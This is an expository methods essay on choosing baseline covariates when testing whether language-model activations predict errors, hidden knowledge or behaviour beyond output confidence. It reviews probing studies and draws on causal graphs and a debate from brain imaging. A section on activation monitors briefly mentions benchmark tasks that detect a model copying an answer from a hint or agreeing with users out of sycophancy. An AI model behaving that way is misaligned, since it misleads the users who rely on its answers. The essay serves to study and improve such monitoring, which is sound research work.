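# Choosing controls when a language model's behaviour is produced by the internal feature under test

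## What a nested test of activations compares

A language model turns text into numbers, transforms them in many successive steps, and converts the result into a prediction of what comes next. Researchers can record the intermediate numbers, called activations, and use them to predict how the model will behave. Often they also want to know whether the activations predict anything that an observer could not have predicted from the model's behaviour alone. They usually test this with a nested test, which compares two predictors of the same outcome, one that uses only covariates and one that uses the same covariates plus the activations. Covariates are other measured variables, such as the length of the question or the probability that the model gave to its answer. If the second predictor does better on new cases, the activations add predictive information beyond the covariates. However, the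 covariates are hard to choose because the model produces its behaviour from the activations under test.

Error detection is a typical case. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) gave two models about 1,750 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity and trained a classifier to predict from activations which answers were wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.792. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one; 0.5 is guessing.) But activations might not be needed for this, because Llama also assigns a probability to each answer letter, and an answer that is only slightly more probable than the alternatives is less likely to be right. So Li and colleagues trained another classifier without activations, using the letter probabilities,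 the text of the question and options, and other information available to an outside observer. It reached 0.747, and a classifier using both sources reached 0.806.

On the multiple-choice questions, adding the activations raised the AUROC by about 0.06. A second task supports the critic's view much more strongly. The models had to give the catalogue identifier of an attack technique or software weakness from its description, and an answer counted as an error if it contained an identifier that does not exist. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, activations alone gave an AUROC of 0.944, far higher than on the multiple-choice questions. But the classifier without activations reached 0.989, and adding the activations raised that by only 0.0016.

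### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token with a list of numbers, called the word embedding, which depends only on which token it is. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which revises it and can add information from earlier tokens. The activations (or hidden state) are a token's list of numbers at a given layer. A site is a combination of a layer and a token position. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers at each site.

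After the last layer, the model converts the list at the latest token into logits, which are scores for every possible next token, and rescales them into probabilities. Sampling then draws one token according to those probabilities. That token joins the text, and the model repeats the computation, so whatever it has written becomes an input to what it computes next. Within the computation at each token, lower layers come before higher layers and the logits come last.

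"Output confidence" can mean several quantities calculated from these probabilities. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) uses two. The first is the average log-probability the model gives the tokens of its own answer. The second is the entropy of the next-token distribution at the end of the prompt, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it.

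The classifier that researchers fit to activations is usually a linear probe. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) writes it, for the correctness of an answer, as

p(z = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b)

where z is 1 for a correct answer, h is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each number in the list, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers fit only w and b, and leave the language model itself unchanged. A good score therefore means that some weighted sum of the activations goes along with correctness. It does not mean that the model makes any use of that sum, as Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, notes in reviewing earlier work on probes.

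### The increment

Write B for the baseline, the set of covariates in the smaller predictor, and H for the activations. The result of a nested test is the increment:

R²(B, H) − R²(B)

R² is the share of the outcome's variance that a predictor explains, measured on held-out cases. For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often use AUROC or log-loss instead, as Li and colleagues did.

The subtraction makes sense only if the larger predictor can use all the information in the smaller one, and a failure to do so can go unnoticed. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, predicted the correctness of answers to logic puzzles from activations early in the model's reasoning. Earlier versions of the analysis compressed 24,576 activation dimensions and a few covariates together before fitting the probe. The covariates kept almost no weight in the compressed data, so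 the "combined" probe was in effect a probe on activations alone. Kirin fixed this by compressing only the activations and adding the covariates afterwards. Li and colleagues instead fitted a separate predictor to each block of information and then combined the scores, so that the activations entered as a single extra column. Even in a sound design, the increment can be slightly negative because extra inputs add noise. One of Li and colleagues' alternative probes gave an increment of −0.0013 on the identifier task, with a confidence interval that included zero.

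The increment also credits all shared information to the baseline. If output confidence and the activations contain the same information about an answer, R²(B) already reflects it, and adding H gains nothing from it. Reversing the order shows how much this matters. On the identifier task, Qwen's activations added 0.0016 to R² when entered after the other information, which added 0.047 when entered after the activations. For Llama on the multiple-choice questions, the activations added more, 0.060 compared with 0.015 for the other information. *Shared circuits* avoids picking an order by averaging each predictor's contribution to R² over every order in which the predictors could enter. A nested test always enters the activations last, which is right only if the baseline should get the credit for shared information.

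The increment also depends on how much the baseline leaves unexplained. On the identifier task, a classifier given only the identifiers in Qwen's response reached 0.983, leaving little room for improvement. Garg isolates this effect with small models trained to pool the results of simulated studies, where the best achievable prediction is known. When Garg changed the data to reveal less about the target, the increment fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The largest increment any representation could have achieved also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the models recovered about 95% of it in both settings. Judging by the two increments alone would have led to the wrong conclusion that the representation had got worse.

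### Conditional probing

Nested tests of activations have a standard formulation in Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*. Their target was an older habit of scoring one probe on the activations and another on the baseline, and then subtracting:

Perf(H) − Perf(B)

They call this subtraction baselined probing. It can miss useful information in H when H and B hold different parts of the answer. For example, most English words nearly always have the same part-of-speech tag, so word identity settles most cases. Suppose a layer encodes the tag only for ambiguous words such as "record". On its own, the layer would score worse than word identity, so the subtraction would give a negative result even though the layer holds exactly the information that word identity lacks.

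Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

Perf([B; H]) − Perf([B; 0])

The square brackets mean that the two lists are joined end to end, and the 0 is a block of zeros in place of the activations. To raise the score, H now needs only to add information that B lacks. The two subtractions measure different things, and published comparisons do not always distinguish them. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) predicted whether irrelevant details in a physics problem would shift a model's confidence. Their probe scored 0.760, and a classifier on output entropy scored 0.727. Those scores help someone who can deploy only one of the two, but they don't show whether combining them would beat the probe alone.

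Hewitt and colleagues ground the method in a theory of usable information, or V-information, from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Ordinary information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. For such an observer an encrypted message is as informative as the plain text, because the observer can always decrypt it. Xu and colleagues instead fix a family V of predictors that the observer may use, for example all linear ones, and define the remaining uncertainty about an outcome Y, given some input R, as the lowest average log-loss that any member of V can reach:

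H_V(Y | R) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[r](y)]

(The H_V here is an entropy, not the activations H.) Usable information is the drop in this uncertainty when the observer gets to see R. Conditional probing, scored by log-loss, estimates the further drop from adding activations to a baseline:

I_V(H → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, H)

The increment in R² is a special case. Xu and colleagues prove that if V contains linear predictions with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, usable information about a numerical outcome equals R² times the outcome's variance. Applying this to both terms above gives the increment, R²(B, H) − R²(B), multiplied by the variance of Y.

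The comparison must be restricted to a family of predictors because activations are a fixed function of the text the model has processed so far. An unlimited observer with all that text could recompute the activations, so receiving them would add nothing. In one version of the multiple-choice test, Li and colleagues included the question, the options and Llama's full response in the baseline, and the activations still added 0.039. Their text predictors were logistic regressions on weighted counts of words and character fragments. The gain is therefore relative to those predictors, and a more capable predictor using the same text might have eliminated it.

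Hewitt and colleagues tested conditional probing on two language models, with word embeddings as the baseline. ELMo has an embedding layer and two further layers, and earlier studies had found more syntax in the first of these two than in the second. Baselined probing for part of speech also gave a higher result for the first, 0.20 bits against 0.16. Conditional probing halved the difference, giving 0.22 bits against 0.20. For grammatical relations between words, the gap shrank from 0.18 bits to 0.13. RoBERTa has twelve layers above its embeddings, and baselined probing suggested that part-of-speech information decays in the later ones. Conditional probing showed that the decay mainly affects information the word embedding already supplied, while information the model worked out from context persists much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on the embedding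 did not change the pattern across RoBERTa's layers.

### Baselines on either side of the activations

A word embedding is upstream of the layers that Hewitt and colleagues probed, so it can affect them but they cannot alter it. An increment over the embedding can therefore be read unambiguously as what later computation made available beyond the word's identity. Garg's baseline, a declared set of simple inputs, is upstream in the same way.

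The probes in *Shared circuits* read activations at the last token of the prompt, and the entropy measure is computed from the logits at that same token. The logits are downstream of the probed activations, so the entropy can reflect whatever the later layers pass on from them. If activations added nothing to a baseline containing this entropy, they might be irrelevant to the outcome, or they might matter a great deal, with the logits carrying their whole contribution. Li and colleagues' baseline includes covariates both upstream and downstream of any feature (an internal variable that the activations encode) already present when the model chose its answer. The prompt text is upstream, and the letter probabilities and generated text are downstream.

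R²(B, H) − R²(B) depends only on how B, H and the outcome vary together. The same pattern can arise whether B helped to produce H or H helped to produce B, so we can't tell from this value which happened.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Causal graphs supply the missing causal order. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first could change the second. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) uses small graphs to decide whether a covariate belongs in a regression meant to estimate the effect of one variable on another. Three of its patterns cover most of the situations that arise in a nested test, if the cause is a feature of the model and the outcome is the correctness of its answer.

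A confounder is a common cause of both:

feature ← question difficulty → correctness

Hard questions may both activate the feature and lead to errors, in which case the feature would predict errors even if it had no effect on them. Holding difficulty fixed removes this association. On 1,164 of Kirin's logic puzzles, activations added 0.153 to a baseline of token log-probabilities. When the baseline also included six facts about each question, such as the prompt length and the number of steps in the proof, activations added 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Difficulty may explain this fall, but some of it may come from a correction Kirin made between the two analyses to how inputs were combined.

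A mediator is a variable through which the cause has its effect:

feature → logits → correctness

The feature shifts the logits, which determine how likely the model is to give each answer. The logits are therefore a mediator, and holding them fixed blocks the effect the researcher wanted to measure. Cinelli and colleagues add that controlling for a consequence of the mediator also blocks part of the effect. Text that the model samples from its logits is such a consequence.

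A collider is a variable that two others affect:

feature → hedging ← medical topic → correctness

Suppose a model hedges its answer when an internal uncertainty feature is strong, and its developers have also trained it to hedge on medical questions. The feature and the topic may be unrelated across all answers. Among hedged answers, however, a weak feature makes a medical topic more likely, because a hedge that appears while the feature is weak was probably caused by the topic. If the model also makes more mistakes on medical questions, controlling for hedging will create an association between a weak feature and errors, even though the feature doesn't affect errors and the two are otherwise unrelated.

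The first two graphs call for opposite treatment of the covariate, but both can produce an increment of exactly zero, because the feature adds nothing to the prediction once the covariate is in the baseline. More data will not distinguish the two graphs. Cinelli and colleagues conclude that telling good controls from bad ones always requires knowledge of the causal structure. Researchers who study language models have an advantage over most others here, since they know the order in which the model computes its activations and logits, but placing a real covariate in the graph still takes care when a feature persists over many tokens.

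Output confidence is an awkward control because it fits the first two graphs at once. Hard questions tend to flatten the model's probabilities, so confidence can serve as a proxy for difficulty when nobody has measured it directly. The feature may flatten them too, in which case confidence also reflects the feature's own effect. Leaving confidence out of the baseline then attributes some of the effect of difficulty to the feature, while including it removes some of the feature's own effect from the estimate.

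Two published drops in the increment need different interpretations because of where the added covariates came from. Kirin's were facts about the question, which the model's activations could not have changed. Li and colleagues added Llama's full response to their multiple-choice baseline, and the increment fell from 0.060 to 0.039, but Llama had written that response. Its wording may have improved the baseline because Llama explains itself differently on hard questions, or because the internal state that the probe detected had also shaped the explanation. The increments of 0.060 and 0.039 fit both explanations equally well.

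## Deciding what question the increment must answer

A researcher who needs to flag wrong answers can use Li and colleagues' increment of 0.039 despite its ambiguity, because it measures how much the activations improve on a detector that already uses Llama's full response. A researcher has to resolve the ambiguity before using the result to decide whether an internal state causes the errors. Researchers often treat a single regression table as an answer to both the detection question and the causal one, and to a third question about what information the model encodes but doesn't express in its response.

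| Question | Outcome | Do output covariates belong in the baseline? | What an increment of zero means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring: does reading activations improve prediction over cheaper signals? | Whatever the monitor has to flag | Yes, if they are available when the decision is due | For this outcome, these signals make the activations unnecessary |
| Hidden information: does the model hold information that its outputs do not express? | A fact, such as whether an answer is true | Yes, as many as possible | The outputs already carry whatever the probe can extract at this site |
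| Contribution: does the feature contribute to the behaviour? | The behaviour itself | Generally not, if the aim is the total effect | Either the feature has no effect, or its effect passes through the outputs |

### Monitoring: improving on cheaper signals

Monitoring is purely a matter of prediction, so a covariate belongs in the baseline if the person running the monitor would have it anyway, whether it is upstream or downstream of the feature. Output probabilities and generated text take almost no extra computation to obtain once the model has answered, and leaving them out would credit the activations with predictive power that these more easily obtained signals can provide. The baseline can include only what is available when the decision is made. For example, a system that must decide before the model answers whether a question deserves extra computation cannot use the answer's wording,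 so that wording does not belong in its baseline.

The easiest signal to obtain is the model's stated confidence. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* asked five open models how sure they were, before and after they answered, and trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of the same prompts. After the answer, the probes' AUROC for correctness exceeded that of the stated confidence by 0.10 on factual recall, 0.07 on mathematics and 0.15 on logical reasoning. Before the answer, the gains were 0.11, 0.05 and 0.09.

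This was a head-to-head comparison rather than a nested test, but a win for the probe still implies a positive increment. A predictor given both inputs could give no weight to the stated confidence and do as well as the probe alone, so, apart from fitting error, adding the activations to the stated confidence must gain at least as much as the probe's lead. However, stated confidence is a weak baseline. On mathematics, its average AUROC in the open models was only 0.62, even after they had answered. The comparison also left out token probabilities, which anyone who can read a model's activations can also read.

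The probes also improved calibration, which is the match between predicted probabilities and actual rates of success. Their calibration error after the answer was lower by 0.17, 0.06 and 0.18 in the three domains. Some of this improvement may have come from the labelled answers used to train the probes, since the stated confidence was not adjusted using labels. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used labelled questions to rescale the confidence of two commercial models, Sonnet and Gemini. Rescaling lowered the pooled calibration error but did not necessarily make the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. An order-preserving rescaling cannot change the AUROC, because the AUROC depends only on how the answers rank. The AUROC gains are therefore better evidence than the calibration gains that the activations added something.

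A gain in AUROC may be too small to improve any decision. Shi and colleagues had committees of three people answer the same 3,957 questions as the models, and looked for rules that would pick the better answer to each question. The committees were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%, and a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 78.0%. For Qwen3.5-9B, whose activations they could read, they tried rules based on linear and nonlinear probes and on other methods that use the model's internals. None consistently did better than always using the more accurate of the two sources. A researcher with a particular decision in mind should therefore report both the increment in AUROC and how much the activations improve that decision.

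For reasoning models, the obvious competitor to a probe is another language model that reads the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards its answer. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, by Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, presents nine tasks on which such a reader does poorly when the test material differs from the material used for tuning. The tasks include predicting whether a model will soon stop reasoning, whether it copied its answer from a hint, and whether it agrees with a user sincerely or out of sycophancy. The paper compares GPT-5.2 as the reader, with or without a handful of labelled examples, against three kinds of probe and a logistic regression on weighted word counts. On six of the nine tasks, the best probe or regression beat the best version of GPT-5.2.

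The stopping task requires careful labelling. Each method had to predict, from part of a Qwen3-32B chain of thought, whether the model would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Because sampling is random, Ivanova and colleagues continued each test passage 50 times and kept it only if at least 45 continuations agreed. Longer passages are more likely to be near the end of the reasoning, so they also balanced the two classes within each length band. Every probe reached an AUROC above 0.90 even when trained on non-mathematical material and tested on mathematics. GPT-5.2 did worse than chance under the same change of material, largely because it nearly always predicted that the reasoning was about to end.

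The word-count classifier reads only the text, and it also far outperformed GPT-5.2 on the stopping task, so beating GPT-5.2 does not show that the activations held something the text did not. Across the seven main tasks, this classifier and one type of probe were the methods that scored significantly above chance on unfamiliar material. The trained classifiers had also learned from about 46,000 labelled passages, while GPT-5.2 had at most a few examples. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that another model or prompt might succeed. These results are good evidence for training a small classifier to monitor reasoning, but much weaker evidence for reading activations, and they do not show that the model was hiding anything.

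### Hidden information: what the outputs leave out

A claim about hidden information needs output covariates in the baseline because the claim is about them: the activations must hold something that the outputs lack. Ideally the baseline would contain every signal that anyone could compute from the outputs. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, built this requirement into a definition of hidden knowledge. For a question q, they take all pairs of a correct answer a and a plausible wrong answer a′, and measure the model's knowledge under a scoring method S as

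K(S) = share of pairs in which S(q, a) > S(q, a′)

An external score uses only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, while an internal score may also use activations. The model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if, averaged over those facts,

K(internal) > max over all external S of K(S) + Δ

where Δ is a margin that rules out chance differences.

Gekhman and colleagues used three external scores, since nobody can try them all: the probability of the model generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the model replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the activations after the model had processed the question and a candidate answer. The researchers used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question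 from the model and added the correct answer if it had not come up.

The probe ranked answers better than all three external scores for every combination of three models and four types of fact. Its relative lead over the best external score averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. Llama's gap was small largely because of the "True" score, which was the best external score in every setting. Without that score, Llama would have seemed to have considerably more hidden knowledge. A better prompt, or a fitted combination of the three scores, might shrink the gaps further, so the 40% is best read as the probe's lead over these three ways of questioning the model.

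One of the questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. When asked to check the answers, it gave "True" a probability of 0.98 for both "BMW Group" and "Volvo Buses", so the check did not separate them. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all four wrong candidates. For about 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

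The same probe looks much less useful as a practical tool. When Gekhman and colleagues used it to choose among the sampled answers, average accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable answer. Choosing among sampled answers can't recover a correct answer that the model never produces, even though such an answer is good evidence of hidden knowledge.

Text the model has read needs separate treatment from text it has written. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and trained probes to make the same judgment. He reports sensitivity as d′, how far apart a score places the two classes, in standard deviations. Zero is chance, and a negative value means the score orders the texts the wrong way round. The probes' median d′ was 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66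 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often close to chance and sometimes well below it. After post-training, Qwen3-8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, so it tended to favour "AI" more strongly for the human texts than for the AI ones.

The activations would clearly add a great deal to a baseline that contains only the models' answers. But simple classifiers on word frequencies matched or beat the probes, with a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages. Even a probe on the average word embedding, before the network had processed anything, reached 1.48. Someone who wants to detect AI-written text could therefore count words without using the activations. The activations do contain information that is missing from the answers, but perhaps only a copy of the input words. To show that a model has computed something from the text, a researcher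 has to include both the input text and the model's answers in the baseline.

Laubrock's other main test is more persuasive on this point because it uses negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". A reader who does not know where Bokaro is cannot tell from the wording whether this is true. Probes identified whether the statements were true with perfect or near-perfect scores in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers until post-training corrected the problem.

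A model that knows a fact and reliably states it would give an increment of zero here. An increment of zero therefore would not show that a model lacks the information, though people often read it that way.

### Contribution: what the feature does to the behaviour

A positive result on hidden information can even count against a contribution to behaviour. The probe's knowledge of who makes the B58 stood out because Gemma's answers did not reflect it. To say that a feature contributes to behaviour is to say that the behaviour would change if the feature did. The total effect of switching a feature F from 0 to 1 on an outcome Y is

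E[Y | do(F = 1)] − E[Y | do(F = 0)]

where E is an average and "do" means setting the feature from outside instead of waiting for cases in which it happens to have that value. Everything computed afterwards is free to respond, including the logits and the text sampled from them.

If the baseline includes the model's outputs, such as its logits, the increment leaves out any effect the feature has through them. For example, when the outcome is the next token, only a random draw decides which token appears once the logits and sampling settings are known. No activation can then improve the prediction, so the increment is zero even for a feature that fully determines the model's choice.

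Correctness is different because it depends on the world as well as on the token. The logits determined how likely Gemma was to write "BMW", but not whether "BMW" was right, so the activations could still help predict correctness. Mishra and colleagues' physics study, which tests whether irrelevant details shift a model's confidence, is closer to the next-token case because its outcome is calculated from the outputs.

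If the question is about the feature's total effect, the baseline should normally include confounders such as question difficulty and exclude anything the model produced after the feature arose. An increment of zero then counts against a total effect, provided that the probe can read the feature and no remaining confounder masks the effect. A positive increment does not prove an effect, because the baseline may have missed a common cause of the feature and the behaviour. Changing the feature inside the model is a more direct test, but many studies have only recorded activations.

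Output covariates belong in the baseline when a researcher wants to estimate a direct effect. Suppose the question is whether an uncertainty feature leads a model to refuse by some route other than lowering its output confidence. Confidence is then the mediator, so the researcher holds it fixed. If nothing else confounds the comparison, an increment of zero would suggest that there is no other route, but the feature might still cause most of the refusals by lowering confidence.

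### The response-time dispute in brain imaging

Brain-imaging researchers have argued for years over a very similar choice, about whether to control for response time rather than output confidence. They study interference tasks, in which participants must ignore a distracter. In the Stroop task, for example, participants name the ink colour of a colour word and ignore the word itself. When the word and the ink disagree, people usually respond more slowly, and a region called the posterior medial frontal cortex usually gives a stronger functional MRI signal, which is an indirect measure of the activity of nearby neurons. According to the conflict-monitoring model, the region is detecting a conflict between two possible responses. Researchers disagree about whether analysts should control for response time before drawing that conclusion.

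One reason to control for response time is that more intense brain activity and longer-lasting activity can produce identical fMRI signals, as Mumford, Bissett and colleagues (2024) point out in *The response time paradox in functional magnetic resonance imaging analyses*. If neurons stay active until the person responds, a slow condition will look like an intense one. Yarkoni, Barch and colleagues (2009), in *BOLD Correlates of Trial-by-Trial Reaction Time Variability in Gray and White Matter*, observed that relatively few studies had included differences in response time between trials. In five datasets from a range of tasks, they found that activation came later on slow trials across a widely distributed set of regions, which suggests that much of the relationship between activation and response time is not specific to conflict. In *Neural Congruency Effects in the Multi-Source Interference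 Task Vanish in Healthy Youth*, Kim, Carp and colleagues (2013) found that controlling for average response time eliminated the difference in young people's brain activity between conflicting and non-conflicting trials.

The defenders of the conflict model reply that conflict makes people slow. *The Congruency Effect in the Posterior Medial Frontal Cortex* quotes them as arguing that even slow trials without a conflicting distracter are slow "precisely because conflict is high", for instance because the person's attention lapsed. On this view, response time is a result of conflict, so controlling for it removes the effect under study. Kim and colleagues explain that the conflict model itself predicts equal activity in trials matched for response time. Both accounts therefore predict that the difference will vanish, so this result cannot decide between them.

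The more useful evidence came from designs in which the two accounts make different predictions. *The Congruency Effect in the Posterior Medial Frontal Cortex* used a simple reaction task, which has no distracter to create conflict, and found that response time predicted the region's signal just as robustly. This makes it harder to argue that differences in response time mainly reflect differences in conflict. In contrast, *A thin line between conflict and reaction time effects* kept response time in the analysis and found that a nearby region, the preSMA, still responded more to conflicting trials at every response speed. Time on task alone does not easily explain a difference that remains after controlling for response time, although controls can also create associations, as in the hedging example above.

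Whether to include response time therefore depends on the question, and the same is true of a model's outputs. An analyst who wants to know whether brain scans add information beyond response time should include it. If conflict slows people down, an analyst who wants to estimate the whole effect of conflict on the brain should leave response time out, but the estimate will then mix the intensity of the activity with its duration. Researchers working on language models can also adapt the simple reaction task by looking for prompts where output confidence varies while the feature under test stays absent.

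### Writing the question down first

It helps to settle the question in writing before choosing any covariates, because it is tempting to decide afterwards that the baseline with the most striking increment was the right one. For a causal version of Li and colleagues' multiple-choice test, a researcher might write: "On cybersecurity questions, the outcome is whether Llama's answer is wrong, the feature is an uncertainty signal at layer 16 and the last token of the prompt, and this test estimates the feature's total effect on the outcome." That sentence already rules out the letter probabilities and the written response as ordinary controls. Changing its last part to "the gain in predicting the outcome over the letter probabilities and the response" would bring both back in. The general form is:

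> On [task and model], the outcome is [Y], the feature is [F] at [layer and token position], and this test estimates [F's total effect on Y / F's direct effect on Y with mediator M held fixed / the gain in predicting Y over available signals S / the information about Y that outputs O do not express].

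## Placing each covariate before or after the feature

Once researchers choose a layer and a token position, they can use the order of the model's computations to tell, for most covariates, whether the covariate could have affected the activations there or been affected by them. Placing the remaining covariates depends on when the feature first appeared, which may be well before the point where the probe reads it.

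### The order of computation

Most models that generate text can only look backwards. When they process a token, they can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. For a site at layer l and token position t, this gives a simple ordering rule:

- Upstream of the site are the tokens up to and including position t, and the activations at lower layers at positions up to t.
- Downstream of the site are the activations at higher layers at position t and later, the logits at t, and every token the model samples afterwards, with whatever it computes from those tokens.

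Some activations have no direct link to the site in either direction. For example, layer 20 at an earlier token cannot feed directly into layer 16 at a later one, because layer 16 takes input only from layer 15. It can still influence layer 16 if the model sampled the next token at that earlier position, because the sampled token becomes part of the text that layer 16 processes. Within a fixed prompt it has no such influence, because the next token is already set regardless of what the model predicts.

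The rule also covers activations recorded afterwards by running the finished response through the model again. Later tokens cannot change activations at earlier positions, so the second run reproduces the original activations, apart from rounding differences. The rule fails for bidirectional models such as RoBERTa.

Covariates from outside the model, such as a person's rating of a question, have no layer or position. Such a covariate is downstream if changing the feature in this one run, while leaving everything before it alone, could have changed the covariate. A difficulty rating given before the run could not have changed, but a quality rating of the model's response could.

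### When the feature is older than the site

Suppose an uncertainty feature appears as soon as a model reads a hard question and stays active while it writes. The response begins "Let me double-check this", and a researcher reads the activations thirty tokens later. The activations at that site cannot have produced the phrase, but the feature could have:

feature at the end of the prompt → "Let me double-check this" → activations at the site

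The phrase is upstream of the site and downstream of the feature. If the researcher wants to know what changing the activations at this one site would do, the phrase is a possible confounder, because it can affect both those activations and the rest of the response. It then belongs in the baseline. If the question is how uncertainty affects the answer in total, the phrase may be one of the ways it does so, and controlling for it would remove part of the effect. (A feature that acts both before and after such a phrase needs the methods discussed later for earlier turns.)

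The same problem arises between layers. Each layer revises the list of numbers it receives, so a feature that a probe reads at layer 16 may already have been present at layer 10. Layer 10 comes before the site being tested, but including its activations in the baseline may control for the feature itself. Hewitt and colleagues' word embeddings largely avoid this problem because they contain nothing the model computed from context.

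The researcher therefore needs to estimate when the feature first appeared, for example by training similar probes at earlier tokens and lower layers and seeing where they start to work. But an early probe may succeed by detecting something else that predicts the outcome, such as the topic of the question, or fail because the feature is present in a form the probe cannot detect. If the evidence is unclear and the question is about a total effect, it is safer to assume that the feature appears as soon as the model has read the text that could trigger it. Everything the model writes in reply then counts as potentially downstream. With this assumption, the researcher may leave out a covariate that would have removed some confounding.

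### Sorting common covariates

The table below assumes that the feature first appears at the end of the current prompt and that the researcher wants its total effect. Some covariates marked as upstream do not affect the feature themselves but are proxies for something that does, such as the difficulty of the question.

| Covariate | Position | Reason | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording and length | Upstream | The model reads the prompt before the feature appears | Someone revised the prompt after seeing the model's responses |
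| Human difficulty ratings | Upstream, as a proxy | People rated the question, not the response | The raters had seen the model's answers |
| Other models' error rates | Upstream, as a proxy | The other models answered in separate runs | A closely related model may have the same feature |
| The same model's pass rate over repeated samples | Treat as downstream | Every sample starts from the same prompt, and so from the same feature | A feature that appears partway through one response cannot affect the other samples |
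| Token entropy | Downstream | It comes from logits that the feature can change | Entropy at a token before the feature appeared |
| Answer log-probability | Downstream | It comes from the same logits | The log-probability of a fixed reference answer looks external, but also comes from these logits |
| Verbal confidence | Downstream | The model writes it after the feature appears | Confidence stated before the answer is still downstream of a feature that the question triggered |
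| Response length | Downstream | The model's own sampling determines where the response ends | The researcher fixed the length in advance |
| Judge scores of the response | Downstream | The judge reads what the model wrote | The judge scored only the question |
| User replies to earlier model turns | Upstream | They are part of the current prompt | The feature was already active in an earlier turn and shaped what the user replied to |
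| Answers under a neutral prompt | Usually upstream, as a proxy | They come from a run without the feature's trigger | The question triggers the feature under both prompts |

The pass rate is the easiest of these covariates to misplace. Suppose a researcher samples 50 answers to a question to measure its difficulty for the model. The prompt determines the activations at its last token, so all 50 attempts start with the same feature at the same strength. If the feature causes errors, the pass rate already includes that effect, even though changing the feature in one run would not alter the pass rate in the others. Controlling for the pass rate therefore removes the effect. The remaining variation is mostly sampling luck, which a feature at the end of the prompt cannot explain.

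The pass rate is a much better control for a feature that appears later in a response. Suppose the model makes a mistake in the tenth line of one response and a feature activates on it. The other 49 responses do not contain that line, so their pass rate measures how hard the question was before the mistake.

Researchers use neutral prompts, such as the same question without a user's opinion, when they suspect that something in the original prompt changed the model's answer. If the feature responds to the opinion, the neutral answer is a useful control because it indicates what the model would have said without the opinion. But a feature that tracks ignorance of the subject is likely to be active under both prompts, and the neutral answer then has the same problem as the pass rate. Reading the probe under the neutral prompt is an easy way to check whether the feature is active there.

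### Five controls in a study of reasoning failures

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, controlled for both upstream and downstream variables. They sampled 144,000 traces (each the reasoning from one attempt at a hard mathematics problem) from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their main probe reads layers 23 and 24 at one token in each step of a trace and predicts whether the final answer will be correct. At the final step, its AUROC was 0.814 for the smaller model and 0.809 for the larger.

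A probe could do this well just by picking up that a problem is hard or that a trace is long. So the researchers fitted a regression that predicts the probe's score from five variables, and kept only the part of the score that the regression did not explain. The AUROC of that remainder was 0.729 for the smaller model and 0.722 for the larger. The five variables fall into three groups:

- Problem difficulty and problem source are upstream. The problems came from two collections that rate difficulty on different scales, so the source also helps to interpret the ratings.
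- Trace length is downstream of any feature that was active when the trace began.
- Answer length and whether the answer is a number could be either. Subhnil and colleagues do not specify whether these describe the reference answer, which is fixed in advance, or the model's own answer.

Trace length is also hard to place relative to the site. The last reading should come at the end of the trace, after nearly all of its tokens. But the researchers found that their recorded positions did not account for padding, so each reading was taken up to 512 tokens too early. In about half of the traces, the reading meant for the final step falls in an earlier step, and part of the trace comes after it.

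When the feature first appears matters more than this error. Subhnil and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which a linear probe at the last token of the prompt separated competition problems that a reasoning model went on to solve from those it failed. Information about likely failure can therefore be present before the trace begins. If this information leads the model to keep checking and retrying, it also lengthens the trace, and adjusting the probe's score for trace length removes some of the information's own influence.

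The probe's score still predicts correctness after a regression on these five variables, with an adjusted AUROC of 0.729. This is relevant to someone monitoring finished traces, but it is much harder to interpret as evidence about what the internal state contributes to failure. Some of the fall from 0.814 probably reflects difficulty, which the researchers were right to remove, and some may reflect the state's own effect on trace length. The difficulty ratings also likely miss part of what makes a problem hard, which would push the adjusted score up. Adjusting for difficulty and source alone would help to separate these explanations.

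The adjusted score's AUROC of 0.729 is not an increment either, so it cannot be compared with the increments of a few hundredths reported earlier. In a linear regression, the squared correlation between the outcome and the part of a score that the covariates don't explain equals the increment in R² from adding that score to the covariates. AUROC has no such identity, and guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 rather than 0.

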